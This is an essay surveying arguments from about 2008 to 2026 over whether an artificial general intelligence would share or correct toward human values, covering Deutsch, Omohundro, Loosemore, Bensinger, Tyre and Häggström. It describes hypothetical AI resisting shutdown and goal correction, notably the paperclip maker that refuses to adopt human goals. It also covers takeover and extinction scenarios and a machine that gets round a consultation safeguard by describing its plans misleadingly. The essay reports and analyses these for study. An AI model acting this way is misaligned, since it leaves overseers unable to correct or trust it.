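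The critic then listed some advantages a machine might have, such as being able to change its own structure, save its state and swap parts of its mind for others. The critic added that a computer can factor a fifteen-digit number in seconds, which no person could be trained to do. Temple replied that a person with a calculator could do it too, and that an AI that tried to factor the number by thinking, as people do, would also be slow. This is a good answer about arithmetic, but it doesn't address saving states or swapping parts, since no tool lets a person do either.

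The critic also worried that an AGI probably wouldn't share our values. Temple replied that the details of a mind's construction matter little, because every universal mind can have the same ideas. This responds to the point about self-modification but not to the one about values, since two minds that can have all the same ideas might still want different things.

Another commenter said that calling the brain a universal thinker was like calling the human leg a universal runner. Temple answered that, with technology, people can run on any surface that anything can run on. The commenter replied that a person couldn't run where a climbing robot modelled on a gecko could, even with the robot's help. Neither of them mentioned a weakness in the analogy, which is that there is a theorem that one general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, but no such theorem about legs. The theorem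 covers only what brains can compute, though, so the commenter could still be right that human thinking has built-in limits.

The same commenter cited Yudkowsky's argument that any rule about all possible minds has an enormous number of chances to be false. Temple objected that this assumes minds lie on a continuum of ability. Computers don't, since even quite simple ones can be universal. His objection helps defend the claim that all general minds have the same reach, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument as applied to rules about what all minds want.

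### Teenagers who think a million times faster

In his 2016 conversation with Harris, Deutsch compared the fear that AIs will escape our control to parents' fears about wayward teenagers. He called it racist to think that AIs would be more dangerous than humans. He expected AIs to revolt as slaves if their makers shackled them, and thought the revolt would be justified.

Harris asked Deutsch to imagine teenagers who were no more intelligent than we are but thought a million times faster. In one week they would do about 19,000 years of thinking, which Harris rounded to 20,000. Their goals could move far from ours before anybody noticed.

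Deutsch replied that these teenagers would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and that after that first year they would want to take us along with them. He said we could adopt any of their ideas that were better than ours and argue them out of any that were worse. But at a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about half a minute, which is too short for anyone to hold a serious conversation with them, let alone change their minds.

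When Harris made a similar point, Deutsch said that slower machines would come first, and that people could use the same technology to speed up their own brains. This is the better part of his answer, but a mind only a thousand times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about nine hours. People would need working brain implants by the time such a mind existed, and the implants would have to keep up with each new generation of machines.

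Harris asked what would happen if implants turned out to be harder to build than superhuman AI. Deutsch thought this implausible, but said the gap in values would then be like the gap between us and our descendants 20,000 years from now, whose values we might find horrible even if they were better than ours. Harris replied that our descendants' values won't threaten us, whereas an AI might decide within our lifetimes that it had a better use for the atoms in our bodies.

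An example from earlier in their conversation also counts against Deutsch. Harris had imagined two skilled surgeons whose friend has appendicitis on an island where everything is as soft as cheese. Deutsch agreed that there might be no knowledge that could save the friend, because nothing on the island could be made into surgical instruments. People facing a much faster AI could be in a similar position, knowing that brain implants were possible but lacking the means to make any.

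In the same discussion, Deutsch argued that anything creative must have a morality, because it has to decide what to do. He said an AI would start with our morality and change it when it saw what it took to be an improvement. He rejected the idea that morality rests on basic goals that nothing can alter. He pointed out that humans are born with a fear of heights, but some turn it into the thrill of parachuting.

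Harris asked whether people could still build a paperclip maximiser if they were foolish enough to try. Deutsch said that our culture has imperfect ways to prevent this, and that "there's no fundamental reason why that can't happen". He added that something of the sort had happened many times before. This suggests he was thinking of human disasters in general, so he may not have meant that a mind could have a goal it was unable to revise. But he accepted Harris's distinction between whether AIs could have ideas forever beyond our understanding and whether they will turn out well. He thinks the first is impossible and the second is possible if we work for it.

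### What equal reach leaves open

Equal reach does not determine what a mind will believe or want. Two identical laptops are both universal computers and can run all the same programs, but one may be running a chess engine and the other a company's payroll. Similarly, if two minds are universal explainers, each could come to understand the other's ideas but may hold different ones.

Deutsch believes that for almost all of our species' existence, which he puts at 50,000 to 200,000 years, people had the same capacity to create knowledge as we do but made hardly any progress because their cultures prevented it. If he is right, universal explainers can go thousands of generations without adopting ideas that are within their reach. An artificial mind might similarly fail to adopt good moral ideas for long enough to do a great deal of harm.

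Understanding an idea also does not mean accepting it. A historian may understand an inquisitor's reasoning well enough to predict his verdicts without feeling any desire to punish heretics.

If Deutsch's conjecture is correct, people could understand an artificial mind's reasons, however strange, given enough time and memory. To conclude that the mind would also come to share our goals, he needs further premises, such as that it would keep criticising its own goals and that, as Deutsch believes, some moral claims are objectively true. Neither follows from the theory of computation.

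### Military power, slavery and human intelligence

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to Deutsch's claim that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense". In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he grants for the sake of argument that human understanding has universal reach. But he argues that humans today still have many shortcomings, so the theory doesn't rule out robots that could exterminate us, and such a difference in military power would surely be important.

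In the comments on his blog, Häggström added that if being a universal explainer protected people from defeat by robots, it would also keep him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. An anonymous defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch had never argued that robots couldn't wipe out humanity, and Deutsch's remarks to Harris confirm this. But the chess example shows how little equal reach might matter in a contest, because Häggström could in principle understand every one of Carlsen's moves, given long enough, and would still lose.

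Temple makes a similar concession, though he doesn't seem to regard it as one. In a passage that the anonymous commenter quotes, he says that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on something, and so wouldn't be superintelligent. But a thousand able people who never disagreed about their aim would be a formidable organisation, and a developer could run many copies of the AGI.

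Temple also objects to attempts to give an AGI goals that suit us. He calls this mind control and argues that it won't work, because nobody can limit what a universal mind can think without destroying nearly all of its usefulness. Häggström answers that an AGI with such goals could still think anything a human could. This seems right, because a goal needn't prevent a mind from having any particular thought. A lifelong vegetarian, for example, can think about how to cook a steak and write a good recipe for it.

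Häggström objected that if giving an AGI our values is slavery, as Temple argues, then bringing up children to share them should be slavery too. The commenter replied that the wrong is in denying any general intelligence freedom of choice and thought. That distinguishes teaching from coercion, but it doesn't settle which of the two AI training resembles. Parents can offer reasons to a child who already has some desires and opinions, whereas developers may be shaping a system's first ones.

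Patel questions whether all humans have the same reach. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't reliably do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. He asks how every human can be a universal explainer if these people could never explain quantum computing.

Deutsch answers that brain damage can limit people but can't explain a figure as high as 24 per cent. He thinks the rest lack the right software, by which he means knowledge and interests. His example is Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and so learned languages they had never wanted to speak. According to *Episode 53*, a podcast episode about an essay by Patel, Hall draws a stronger conclusion from universality, that everyone has an equal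 capacity to learn.

Patel replies with evidence from identical twins who grew up in different families. He says their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggests that the real cause might be something nobody has measured. For example, adults might unknowingly treat children differently at age three or four because of some feature of their appearance, which identical twins would share. Patel objects that adoptive parents in different homes would have to respond to this feature in much the same way, yet researchers have never found it.

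Patel makes the stronger case in this exchange. Deutsch asks people who claim that the human mind has limits to explain why, but here he relies on a cause that he can't identify. The twin evidence does not refute universality, however, because genes might affect how quickly people learn or how much they can hold in mind at once, and Deutsch's theory allows for differences in speed and memory. But Patel's evidence suggests that such differences can matter a great deal in practice, since someone who would need several lifetimes to learn quantum computing will never learn it, even if they could in principle.

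### Why Deutsch does not count language models as minds

Deutsch doesn't apply any of this to today's AI systems. The summary of his talk with Siskin says that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that an AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of an AGI. He told Patel that a program could make a fortune on the stock market by finding complicated trades, but that the valuable idea would have come from the person who built it. When Patel pointed out that recent game-playing programs start almost blank and learn for themselves, Deutsch replied that this might work for chess but not for the economy, where most value comes from new ideas. He said that an AGI could have the idea for the smartphone, but that no AI could.

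Deutsch argues this partly because he thinks knowledge can't come from extrapolating past experience. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion, mentions his example of dates. A person who has only ever seen years that begin with 19 can still expect the year after 1999 to begin with 20. A reader objects that people must have learned this from experience too, such as from their parents and teachers. Deutsch could reply that they learned an explanation of how calendars work, not just a pattern in the dates they had seen. But language models train on text that contains many explanations, including of calendars, so the example doesn't show that a model could only continue the pattern.

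In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch whether a hypothetical future model would convince him that it was AGI. Altman was at an event in Berlin, and the host surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman described a model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes him as adding that the model could tell the story of how it did this, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that when asked whether this would be AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

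Some reports turned this into a general test for AGI, but according to The Decoder, Deutsch thinks nobody can test for AGI the way they would test software. He thinks we recognise people as general intelligences by telling their story, including how they came to care about a problem. A model's own account of its motives would be weak evidence of this, because a language model can write a plausible account whether or not it is true. The story would be much easier to fake than a correct theory of quantum gravity. Records of the model's work would be more useful, especially if they showed that it had picked the problem without anyone suggesting it.

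The answer makes Deutsch's view of language models open to refutation. Altman specified that GPT-8's work would still look like the output of a language model, and Deutsch did not object, so he doesn't rule out a mind just because of the form its answers take. Some other sceptics would be harder to persuade. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers design these models to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so it is circular to use those signs as evidence of intelligence.

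Salvaggio was responding to a *Nature* commentary that claimed language models are already general intelligences because they perform well in many fields. That is not enough to meet Deutsch's standard. Claude's work on Anthropic's code doesn't meet it either, since people still set its direction. Even a model that proved an important theorem would meet only part of the standard if a mathematician had told it what to prove.

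Such a proof would still be a problem for some of Deutsch's followers. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* claims that language models only remix what already exists, whereas people create explanations that past data did not contain. If nobody had proved the theorem before, the proof wasn't in the model's training data. A follower could call the proof a remix of older methods, but so are many human proofs.

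If Deutsch is right that language models are not minds, his reasons for optimism about AGI don't apply to them. He expects an AGI to be open to argument because it would be a person, able to create explanations and improve its own morality. A system that only turns prompts into output might lack these abilities, and it could still do serious harm if people gave it enough control over money, laboratories or weapons.

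## Whether a mind would correct the faulty goals it was built with, 2008 to 2021

Deutsch expects an artificial general intelligence to improve the ideas it starts with, including its goals. Three years before his book appeared, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in a talk that a sufficiently powerful AI would try to improve almost everything about itself except its goals (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

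### How an agent judges a change to its goals

Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever its goal or design. Once such a system is capable enough, it can rewrite its own software. A faster way of learning would help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for one. A change to its goals would last just as long, but the system would judge that change by its current goals. In Omohundro's example, a malicious arsonist suggests that an agent that loves books change its goal to burning them. The agent would be content to burn books after the change, but it still loves them when it makes the decision, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

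Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it expects to make 1,000 if it keeps that goal. We ask it to adopt our goals instead. It predicts that it would then spend most of its time on things people need more, and would make only 10 paperclips. It judges the change by its current goal, so it refuses because it would make fewer paperclips.

In this example, the machine has two bugs. The first is in the routine that bends the wire, and it spoils a fifth of the output, so the machine has to throw away 250 of the 1,250 clips it makes. The second is in the goal. The designers wanted staples, but somebody wrote "paperclips" by mistake.

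| Change the machine considers | Paperclips it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | |
| Adopt human goals | 10 | Refuses |
| Repair the bending routine | 1,250 | Makes the repair |
| Make staples, as its designers intended | 0 | Refuses |

The machine will repair the first bug as long as it loses fewer than 250 clips by doing the work. It has no reason to repair the second, even if it has read the designers' emails and could explain exactly how the mix-up happened, because knowing this doesn't give staples any value in its calculations.

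A machine built to make paperclips would want to correct some coding errors but not others. If a programmer mistakenly types a minus sign in the code that plans wire deliveries, the machine will make fewer clips and will want to remove the error. If the same mistake is in the rule that scores outcomes, the machine will want as few paperclips as possible, and it will have the same reason to keep that goal as it would have had to keep the intended one.

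If the designers had instead given the machine the goal of making whatever they wanted, "paperclips" would be a mistaken belief about their wishes, and the machine would switch to staples as soon as it learned they wanted those. Much of the later dispute is about whether designers could give a machine such a goal, and whether a clever machine might adopt one by itself.

Omohundro also describes a fault in an agent's goals that it would want to repair. Someone might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He would keep driving from one city to the next, using up time and fuel, and never end up better off by his own standards. Other people could also offer him a series of trades that he would accept and that would leave him poorer. An AI that examined itself would try to remove such inconsistencies before anybody took advantage of them. A mind can improve its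 goals this way without outside help, but the repair only makes them consistent. It would not change a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because that goal is already consistent.

He gives three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own goals, such as wanting its stored goal to have the value zero. It might delete part of a very long goal to save storage space, if it expected never to need that part. In the third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to its opponents to deter them from attacking. In all three cases, the agent still uses its old goals to decide whether to make the change.

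The same reasoning applies when somebody else tries to repair the faulty goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) says that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it would play no more chess. It would have a similar reason to resist a programmer who tried to give it a different goal. But Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might still be able to build a machine that accepts correction.

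Omohundro's argument also assumes an agent that can foresee the effects of a change, compare the results and decide for itself whether to go ahead. But people often acquire new aims through age, habit or the company they keep, without deciding to. Developers can change a language model's goals by training it further, without its agreement. Omohundro expects AIs to become more like his ideal agent as they improve themselves, because inconsistency is wasteful. That is a reasonable prediction, but in 2008 there was no self-improving AI to test it on.

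### The nanny with a dopamine drip

A machine clever enough to protect its goals could also notice that its designers had made a mistake. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that it would act on this knowledge. The title refers to a scenario from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward.

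Richard Loosemore thinks this scenario contradicts itself, because the machine would have to act as if it were infallible while knowing that it isn't. Any intelligent machine, he says, would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probability estimates contain errors, and that it often has to stop searching for a better answer before it has looked everywhere. If its programmers told it that the drip plan resulted from a design error, it could go ahead only by treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

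In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that he posted on LessWrong in 2015, Loosemore adds that a machine like this would probably have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

This is a strong argument against a nanny that is wrong about the facts. A machine that expected people to welcome the drip, and took no notice when they fought it off, would be bad at predicting human behaviour and probably much else. But a nanny could predict their reaction perfectly and still go ahead. A commenter on the longer version describes an AI whose programmers tried to write code for benevolence but wrote code for something else. The commenter calls what the code specifies B001 and what people mean by benevolence B002. The AI may understand the difference, but the commenter asks why a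 machine programmed to maximise B001 would change itself to maximise B002.

Loosemore replied that this merely repeated the position he had refuted. Another commenter explained the gap more precisely, saying that a machine can be uncertain about the world, and even about logic, without being uncertain about its highest goal. A mistake in that goal also differs from most mistakes in reasoning because it doesn't stop the machine from achieving what it is trying to do. Poor beliefs about chemistry will prevent a machine from making the drug, but a machine with excellent beliefs will make it even if that is the wrong goal.

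In both versions, Loosemore imagines what the nanny would have to reply when its programmers object. In the 2014 paper, it replies only that it doesn't care. In the 2015 version, it adds that its conclusions must be correct because of the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The 2015 reply is absurd in the way he says it is, but the 2014 reply might be true, since the machine could agree that its programmers had intended something else and still have no goal that gave their intentions any weight.

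Loosemore also suggests a safeguard he calls checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. In a comment on the longer version, he says the machine should consult everybody about a forceful plan and give it up if anyone objects.

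He is right that a rule to ask first is safer than an instruction to maximise satisfaction. A machine that followed his rule would never put anyone on a drip against their will. But the programmers would still have to get the rule right. If it allowed a machine to describe its plan misleadingly and count a lack of objections as permission, for example, the machine would have no reason to close the loophole, just as the paperclip maker has no reason to switch to staples.

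Loosemore blames the frightening scenarios on one kind of design, in which explicit logical statements fix the machine's goals. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints influence every decision and no single line of code settles it. He notes that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people are all of the swarm kind. He predicts that a machine of the logical kind would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to use swarm relaxation.

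A goal that depends on many constraints is less likely to go badly wrong because of one bad line, and today's neural networks are more like Loosemore's swarm than a list of logical statements. But the constraints still have to favour what people want. The seven billion people he cites as examples include extortionists, who know their victims object and extort them anyway.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on LessWrong, had already answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument. He compares a superintelligent AI to a genie asked to fulfil someone's values. If the result is horrible, we tend to assume that the genie was too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it, or malicious. Bensinger adds that it may have understood the wish but not cared what the person meant. It is intelligent enough to work out what we value, but what it does with that knowledge depends on its own goals.

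Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell an AI to replace its goals with better ones once it is clever enough to know what they are. They have to write this instruction into a first version, which he calls the seed, before there is a superintelligence to interpret it. They also have to give the seed some criterion for recognising better goals. If they get the criterion slightly wrong, the AI will change itself to fit the wrong criterion, and will use its later intelligence to apply that criterion rather than correct it.

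Bensinger accepts that programmers could avoid this by making an AI that cared about their intentions, which would then correct many of their other mistakes. But he thinks working out how to build such an AI would amount to solving the whole problem. He also expects ability to come more easily than good values, because a machine constantly gets feedback on whether its plans work, and similar feedback on its answers to moral dilemmas is much harder to arrange.

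Bensinger argues more convincingly than Loosemore that intelligence alone would not lead a machine to correct its goals. Loosemore shows at most that sensible designers could build a machine that defers to them, which is a different claim. Bensinger was less accurate about how people would build AI. He worried that a seed AI might be too simple to understand the instruction to do what its makers meant. Today's developers start with a language model that already understands such instructions fairly well, then train it to follow them. They no longer have to define every human concept in code, but they still have to make the model act on what it understands.

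### Goals as ideas that a mind can criticise

Critical rationalists reject the assumption, shared by Omohundro and Loosemore's critics, that a mind judges everything else by some top-level goal. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* (Tyre, 2021) describes their view. Eli Tyre had been debating Deutsch's followers on Twitter, and before replying he wrote a summary of their position that, as far as he could tell, everyone involved accepted.

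According to the summary, a creative mind's goals are ideas like its other ideas. The mind can think of alternatives, criticise them and replace the ones that fail, so its goals tend to improve. An AGI would probably start with some leanings from the details of its design, but as a universal explainer it could overcome them, much as Deutsch's parachutists overcome their fear of heights.

Like Temple, the summary says that fixing an AGI's goals would either cripple or enslave it, because its makers would have to stop it from criticising some of its own ideas. This could plausibly cripple it if the ideas in a mind are closely connected. A programmer who wanted to protect one idea from criticism would have to block every line of thought that might cast doubt on it, and couldn't know in advance which those were. For some Victorians, for example, thinking about geology led to doubts about religion.

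But Häggström's answer to Temple suggests that a mind can keep a goal without any block of this kind. Omohundro's paperclip maker is free to think about other goals, and it keeps its own because replacing it would be a mistake when judged by that goal.

The summary does admit that an AGI might get "hung up" on some set of ideas for a while, as people do in a neurosis, and that a powerful one might do a lot of damage before it recovered. The critical rationalists consider this a much smaller worry than the claim that building AGI would probably lead to disaster.

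### Tyre's reply

Tyre agrees with much of this. He accepts that goals are ideas, in the sense that they are information in memory like everything else a mind knows. He expects an AGI's goals to change even more easily than ours, because it could edit its own code, while people can't yet rewire their own neurons. He also thinks it would be abhorrent to lock his present values into an AGI, partly because he expects some of them to be mistaken. He disagrees about what happens when a mind criticises a goal.

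Tyre starts with a student who plans to become a doctor and is having second thoughts. The student might ask whether he would be happier as a philosopher, or whether he could save more lives by working in finance and giving a tenth of his salary to fight malaria. He might realise that he chose medicine because he thought his parents would love him only if he became a doctor. In each case, he judges the goal of becoming a doctor by something else he cares about, such as happiness, saving lives or running his own life. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then have more orange things, the claim would be true, but it would give him no reason to do it unless he already cared how many things were orange. Tyre concludes that a mind always criticises a goal by the other goals it holds.

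The student can criticise those other goals too. If he wants to be a doctor for the money, he can ask what the money is for, and the answer might be security or good holidays. He can then question the value of security, but he can't go on finding new goals forever. Tyre says the chain must either reach a final goal or go round in a circle, so that the student values X because of Y, Y because of Z, and Z because of X. Tyre suggests treating such a circle as one final goal, since it supports other goals and gets no support from outside.

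This second step is less secure than the first. Goals that form a circle can still conflict, and a mind might settle the conflict by dropping one of them. Tyre himself expects criticism to remove goals that contradict each other until the rest fit together, and Omohundro expects much the same of circular preferences. But then criticism from within can change the contents of the box, which it can't do to a single final goal.

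Tyre next claims that minds can criticize their own goals and still settle on different ones. He imagines a safe pill that permanently changes a person's sex drive. He says that asexual people generally wouldn't take a pill to increase theirs, because it would give them a new need to satisfy. People with a high sex drive are just as strongly opposed to losing it, since they would then have much less sex. Both groups can think freely about the choice and still stay as they are. Tyre suspects that people with empathy and high-functioning sociopaths would likewise refuse to become like each other.

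The evidence for this is thin. Tyre bases the first example on a worksheet he has handed out many times in workshops, but the question on it was whether people would rather press a button to make everyone in the world asexual or one to make everyone bisexual, not whether they would change their own sex drive. He describes the example about sociopaths as speculation, based on a vague memory of a book. Still, the examples only need to show that opposite preferences can both survive reflection, and that is easy to believe from ordinary life. For example, few people who love music would agree to stop loving it for more free time.

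As an extreme case, Tyre imagines a paperclip maximiser that is fully creative and often thinks of new goals, but adopts one only if doing so would lead to more paperclips. He argues that critical rationalists in particular should accept that such a mind is possible, since they hold that a computer can run any program. But that doesn't settle whether there could be a program that is creative about everything else and still applies the same test to its goals forever, which is what the critical rationalists doubt.

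Tyre's last step is to explain why moral argument often works between people. Most humans are born with a dislike of pain, a capacity for loneliness, some sense of fairness, empathy, and a wish for others to think well of them. If Bob tells Alice that her large car will harm future generations and she says she doesn't care about them, he can appeal to her sense of fairness or her dislike of suffering. These feelings evolved because they solved particular problems for our ancestors. Tyre says that another species, bred for intelligence until it could reason as generally as we can, would have quite different urges. An AI produced by a training process might have even stranger urges.

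Tyre tests this on his own ideals. He values free speech partly because it inspires him and partly because it helps a society correct its errors and become richer. Even the second reason would mean nothing to a mind that didn't care whether human societies did well. He also borrows an example from a Yudkowsky story about aliens who eat most of their own children. In their evolution, parents who spared their young were cheating the group, so the aliens came to feel about eating children roughly as we feel about honour and friendship. Their word for "good" means to eat children. Tyre asks what moral argument we could offer them.

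Persuading the aliens would be difficult, but perhaps not hopeless. They value friendship, honour and the good of the tribe, so a human could at least ask whether the tribe still needs to eat its children now that it has plenty of food. By Tyre's account, the paperclip maximiser is impossible to persuade because its goal has almost nothing in common with ours, not because it has only one goal. How far we could argue with an artificial mind would therefore depend on how many of its goals overlapped with ours, and his argument gives no way to estimate that.

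Tyre also warns against trusting an argument just because it appeals to us. One of his opponents suggested that AGIs whose only goal was to understand the universe would keep human civilisation going, because they could learn about politics from it. Tyre replies that they could instead read our books, take control of the world and run experiments on small groups of people. Showing that keeping our civilisation would serve their goal isn't enough, since another plan might serve it better.

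His conclusion that human extinction is the default outcome needs more support than this. He assumes for the sake of discussion that AGIs could destroy humanity if they wanted to. He admits that alien goals don't in themselves imply a wish to do so, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument that almost any goal would lead an AGI to seize resources people need. The essay does support the narrower claim that a mind willing to criticise its goals won't necessarily end up with good ones.

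### What critical rationalists can answer

A critical rationalist can object that Tyre is looking for a foundation where none is needed. Popper held that people can find errors in an idea even though nobody can justify it by tracing it back to something certain. An editor can see that two chapters of a book contradict each other without knowing which is right. Similarly, a mind might find that one of its goals conflicts with another, or rests on a false belief, without having a final goal to measure everything against.

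Tyre anticipates part of this. He says that when one goal "justifies" another, he means only that it explains why someone cares, not that it proves the goal correct. But critical rationalists can reply that people often hold a goal because of an explanation, and that facts can damage the explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch imagines an American slave in the nineteenth century writing a bestselling book. The book might have ruined the explanation through which many people understood the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, even though it wouldn't have logically refuted the claim. Those people might then have begun to question their beliefs about persons and about a good society.

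This is a good account of how much moral change happens. It shows that facts can do more to change goals than Tyre's examples suggest, because a single discovery can upset many connected beliefs. Tyre could reply that the readers in Deutsch's example already wanted to think of themselves as just, so they needed an explanation of why slavery was acceptable. The paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't depend on an explanation, so a discovery couldn't undermine it in this way.

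Critical rationalists can also point to the many people who have given up aims they were born with. Monks give up sex, hunger strikers refuse food, and some soldiers throw themselves on grenades to save their friends. Tyre would say that each of them acted for the sake of something else he cared about, such as God, justice or loyalty. But those concerns needn't be inborn. A mind might replace all its original goals one at a time, judging each by the standards of the rest, just as a crew can replace every plank of a ship at sea while standing on the others. Tyre accepts that people can alter or even eliminate most of their inborn urges with enough work, but he isn't sure whether a mind could abandon every goal it started with.

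So a mind's first goals may influence its later ones much less than the paperclip example suggests, at least if it starts with several. A system trained on human writing and many kinds of task seems more likely to start with several goals than with one. But the ship comparison doesn't show which goals a mind will end up with. Two minds that start with different goals and revise them by their own standards may never arrive at the same ones.

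Another reply to Omohundro draws on Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. A creative machine therefore can't be sure that its next idea won't change how it sees its goal. Even the paperclip maker will face questions its designers never considered, such as whether a clip too small to hold any paper counts as a paperclip. Its goal as written may not answer them, in which case whatever else is in its mind will help to decide.

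This makes it doubtful that a goal could stay exactly the same while everything else a mind knows changes, but it doesn't show that the goal would improve. A judge's reading of a law may shift over the years as she applies it to cases she couldn't have predicted, without becoming any kinder. The paperclip maker could likewise settle every new question about what counts as a paperclip and never come to care about people.

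The two sides still disagree about whether a mind could be creative about everything else and yet want something for no reason. Tyre thinks that every mind, including ours, ultimately wants some things for no reason. The critical rationalists think that a goal immune to criticism would be a defect in the mind's creativity, and that a mind with such a defect wouldn't be a universal explainer. Neither side can settle this by pointing to people, because people have many goals, and it is hard to tell whether someone who changes his mind has found an error in a goal or has only discovered that he cared more about another.

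Tyre also expects criticism to lead minds with different starting points to different conclusions, while many critical rationalists expect it to bring them closer to agreement, because they think there are moral truths to find. Without that premise, the freedom to criticise its goals would let an artificial mind abandon its first ones, but would give it no particular reason to move towards ours.

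## Whether a more intelligent mind would be more moral, 2012 to 2026

If there are moral truths, a mind that criticises its own goals might discover them and come to want better things. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist holds that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Anti-realists think that moral claims depend on what people care about. Those who expect intelligent machines to be kind are often realists, but realism alone doesn't imply that a machine would discover moral truths or want to act on them.

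### What the hopeful conclusion needs

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, adds two conditions. The machine must be able to learn what the moral truths are, and learning them must make it act on them. Moral internalism is the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. Häggström calls the whole combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

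The motive would also have to be strong. Many smokers believe they ought to stop, and to some degree want to, but still light another cigarette. A machine might likewise have some motive to spare people and a stronger one to make paperclips.

A more intelligent mind might also become moral too late to prevent harm. People kept slaves for thousands of years before most of them came to think slavery was wrong. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the view that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. One of its readers suggested that if morality followed from game theory, the mathematics of how agents' choices affect one another, the calculation might be so hard that a superintelligence would kill everyone long before it finished and came to regret the killing.

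In the 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would accept or lean towards both premises. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

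### Deutsch on moral knowledge

Deutsch is a realist, and he argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He includes moral knowledge in this, so he expects a mind better than ours at creating explanations to develop better ethics too.

Deutsch thinks moral knowledge is possible even though no experiment can test a moral claim, because an experiment is only one way to criticise a guess. He told Harris that experimental testing separates science from philosophy, but that the distinction between reason and unreason is more important, and that science and philosophy both belong with reason. If he is right, a moral idea can fail because it contradicts itself, depends on a false belief or creates the problem it was supposed to solve.

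The claim about evil is harder to assess, because "lack of knowledge" could mean ignorance of facts or ignorance of what is worth wanting. Doctors who bled their patients did harm because they didn't know how disease works, and better medicine ended the practice. But a skilled poisoner may know more about toxins than most doctors do. Deutsch can say that the poisoner lacks moral knowledge, but then the claim no longer implies that a mind with superb knowledge of chemistry and human behaviour will acquire moral knowledge too. He needs the further premise that a mind can't get very far with one kind of knowledge while neglecting the other. His followers' claim that shielding some ideas from criticism cripples a mind might supply that premise. This may be true of people, who often have to deceive themselves to keep doing wrong, but a machine that openly wanted paperclips would have no need to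 deceive itself.

Deutsch doesn't claim that moral progress is certain. He told Harris that nothing guarantees that civilisation or our species will survive, but that we can survive and know in principle how to. In February 2026 an interviewer who found his views on AI risk puzzling questioned him in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. They discussed whether the values of AGIs and humans would converge, whether moral arguments always change what we do, and whether an AGI's starting values matter.

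Häggström, taking up a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures a mind's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order holds, every path leads to the same place. There might also be a limited number of end points, with a mind's starting goals determining which one it reaches. Designers would then have to make sure that the mind started with goals that lead to the right one.

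This picture suggests a more modest version of Deutsch's view. He expects AGIs to begin with our culture's ideas, so he needs only to claim that minds which start with ideas like ours and remain open to criticism tend to improve morally, not that every possible mind would reach the same moral conclusions. A sand-counter with no human ideas could then stay as it was without refuting him. But the modest version gives no reassurance about a machine whose makers failed to give it our ideas at the start.

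### Whether a goal can be irrational in itself

If some goals are irrational in themselves, a mind could discover that its own goal is irrational without first caring about anything the goal damages. Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is a useful test, because the man makes no mistake about the facts. He knows that an operation next Tuesday will hurt as much as one on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He doesn't care about it in advance, even though he doesn't believe that Tuesdays are sacred or that he will have forgotten the pain by Wednesday.

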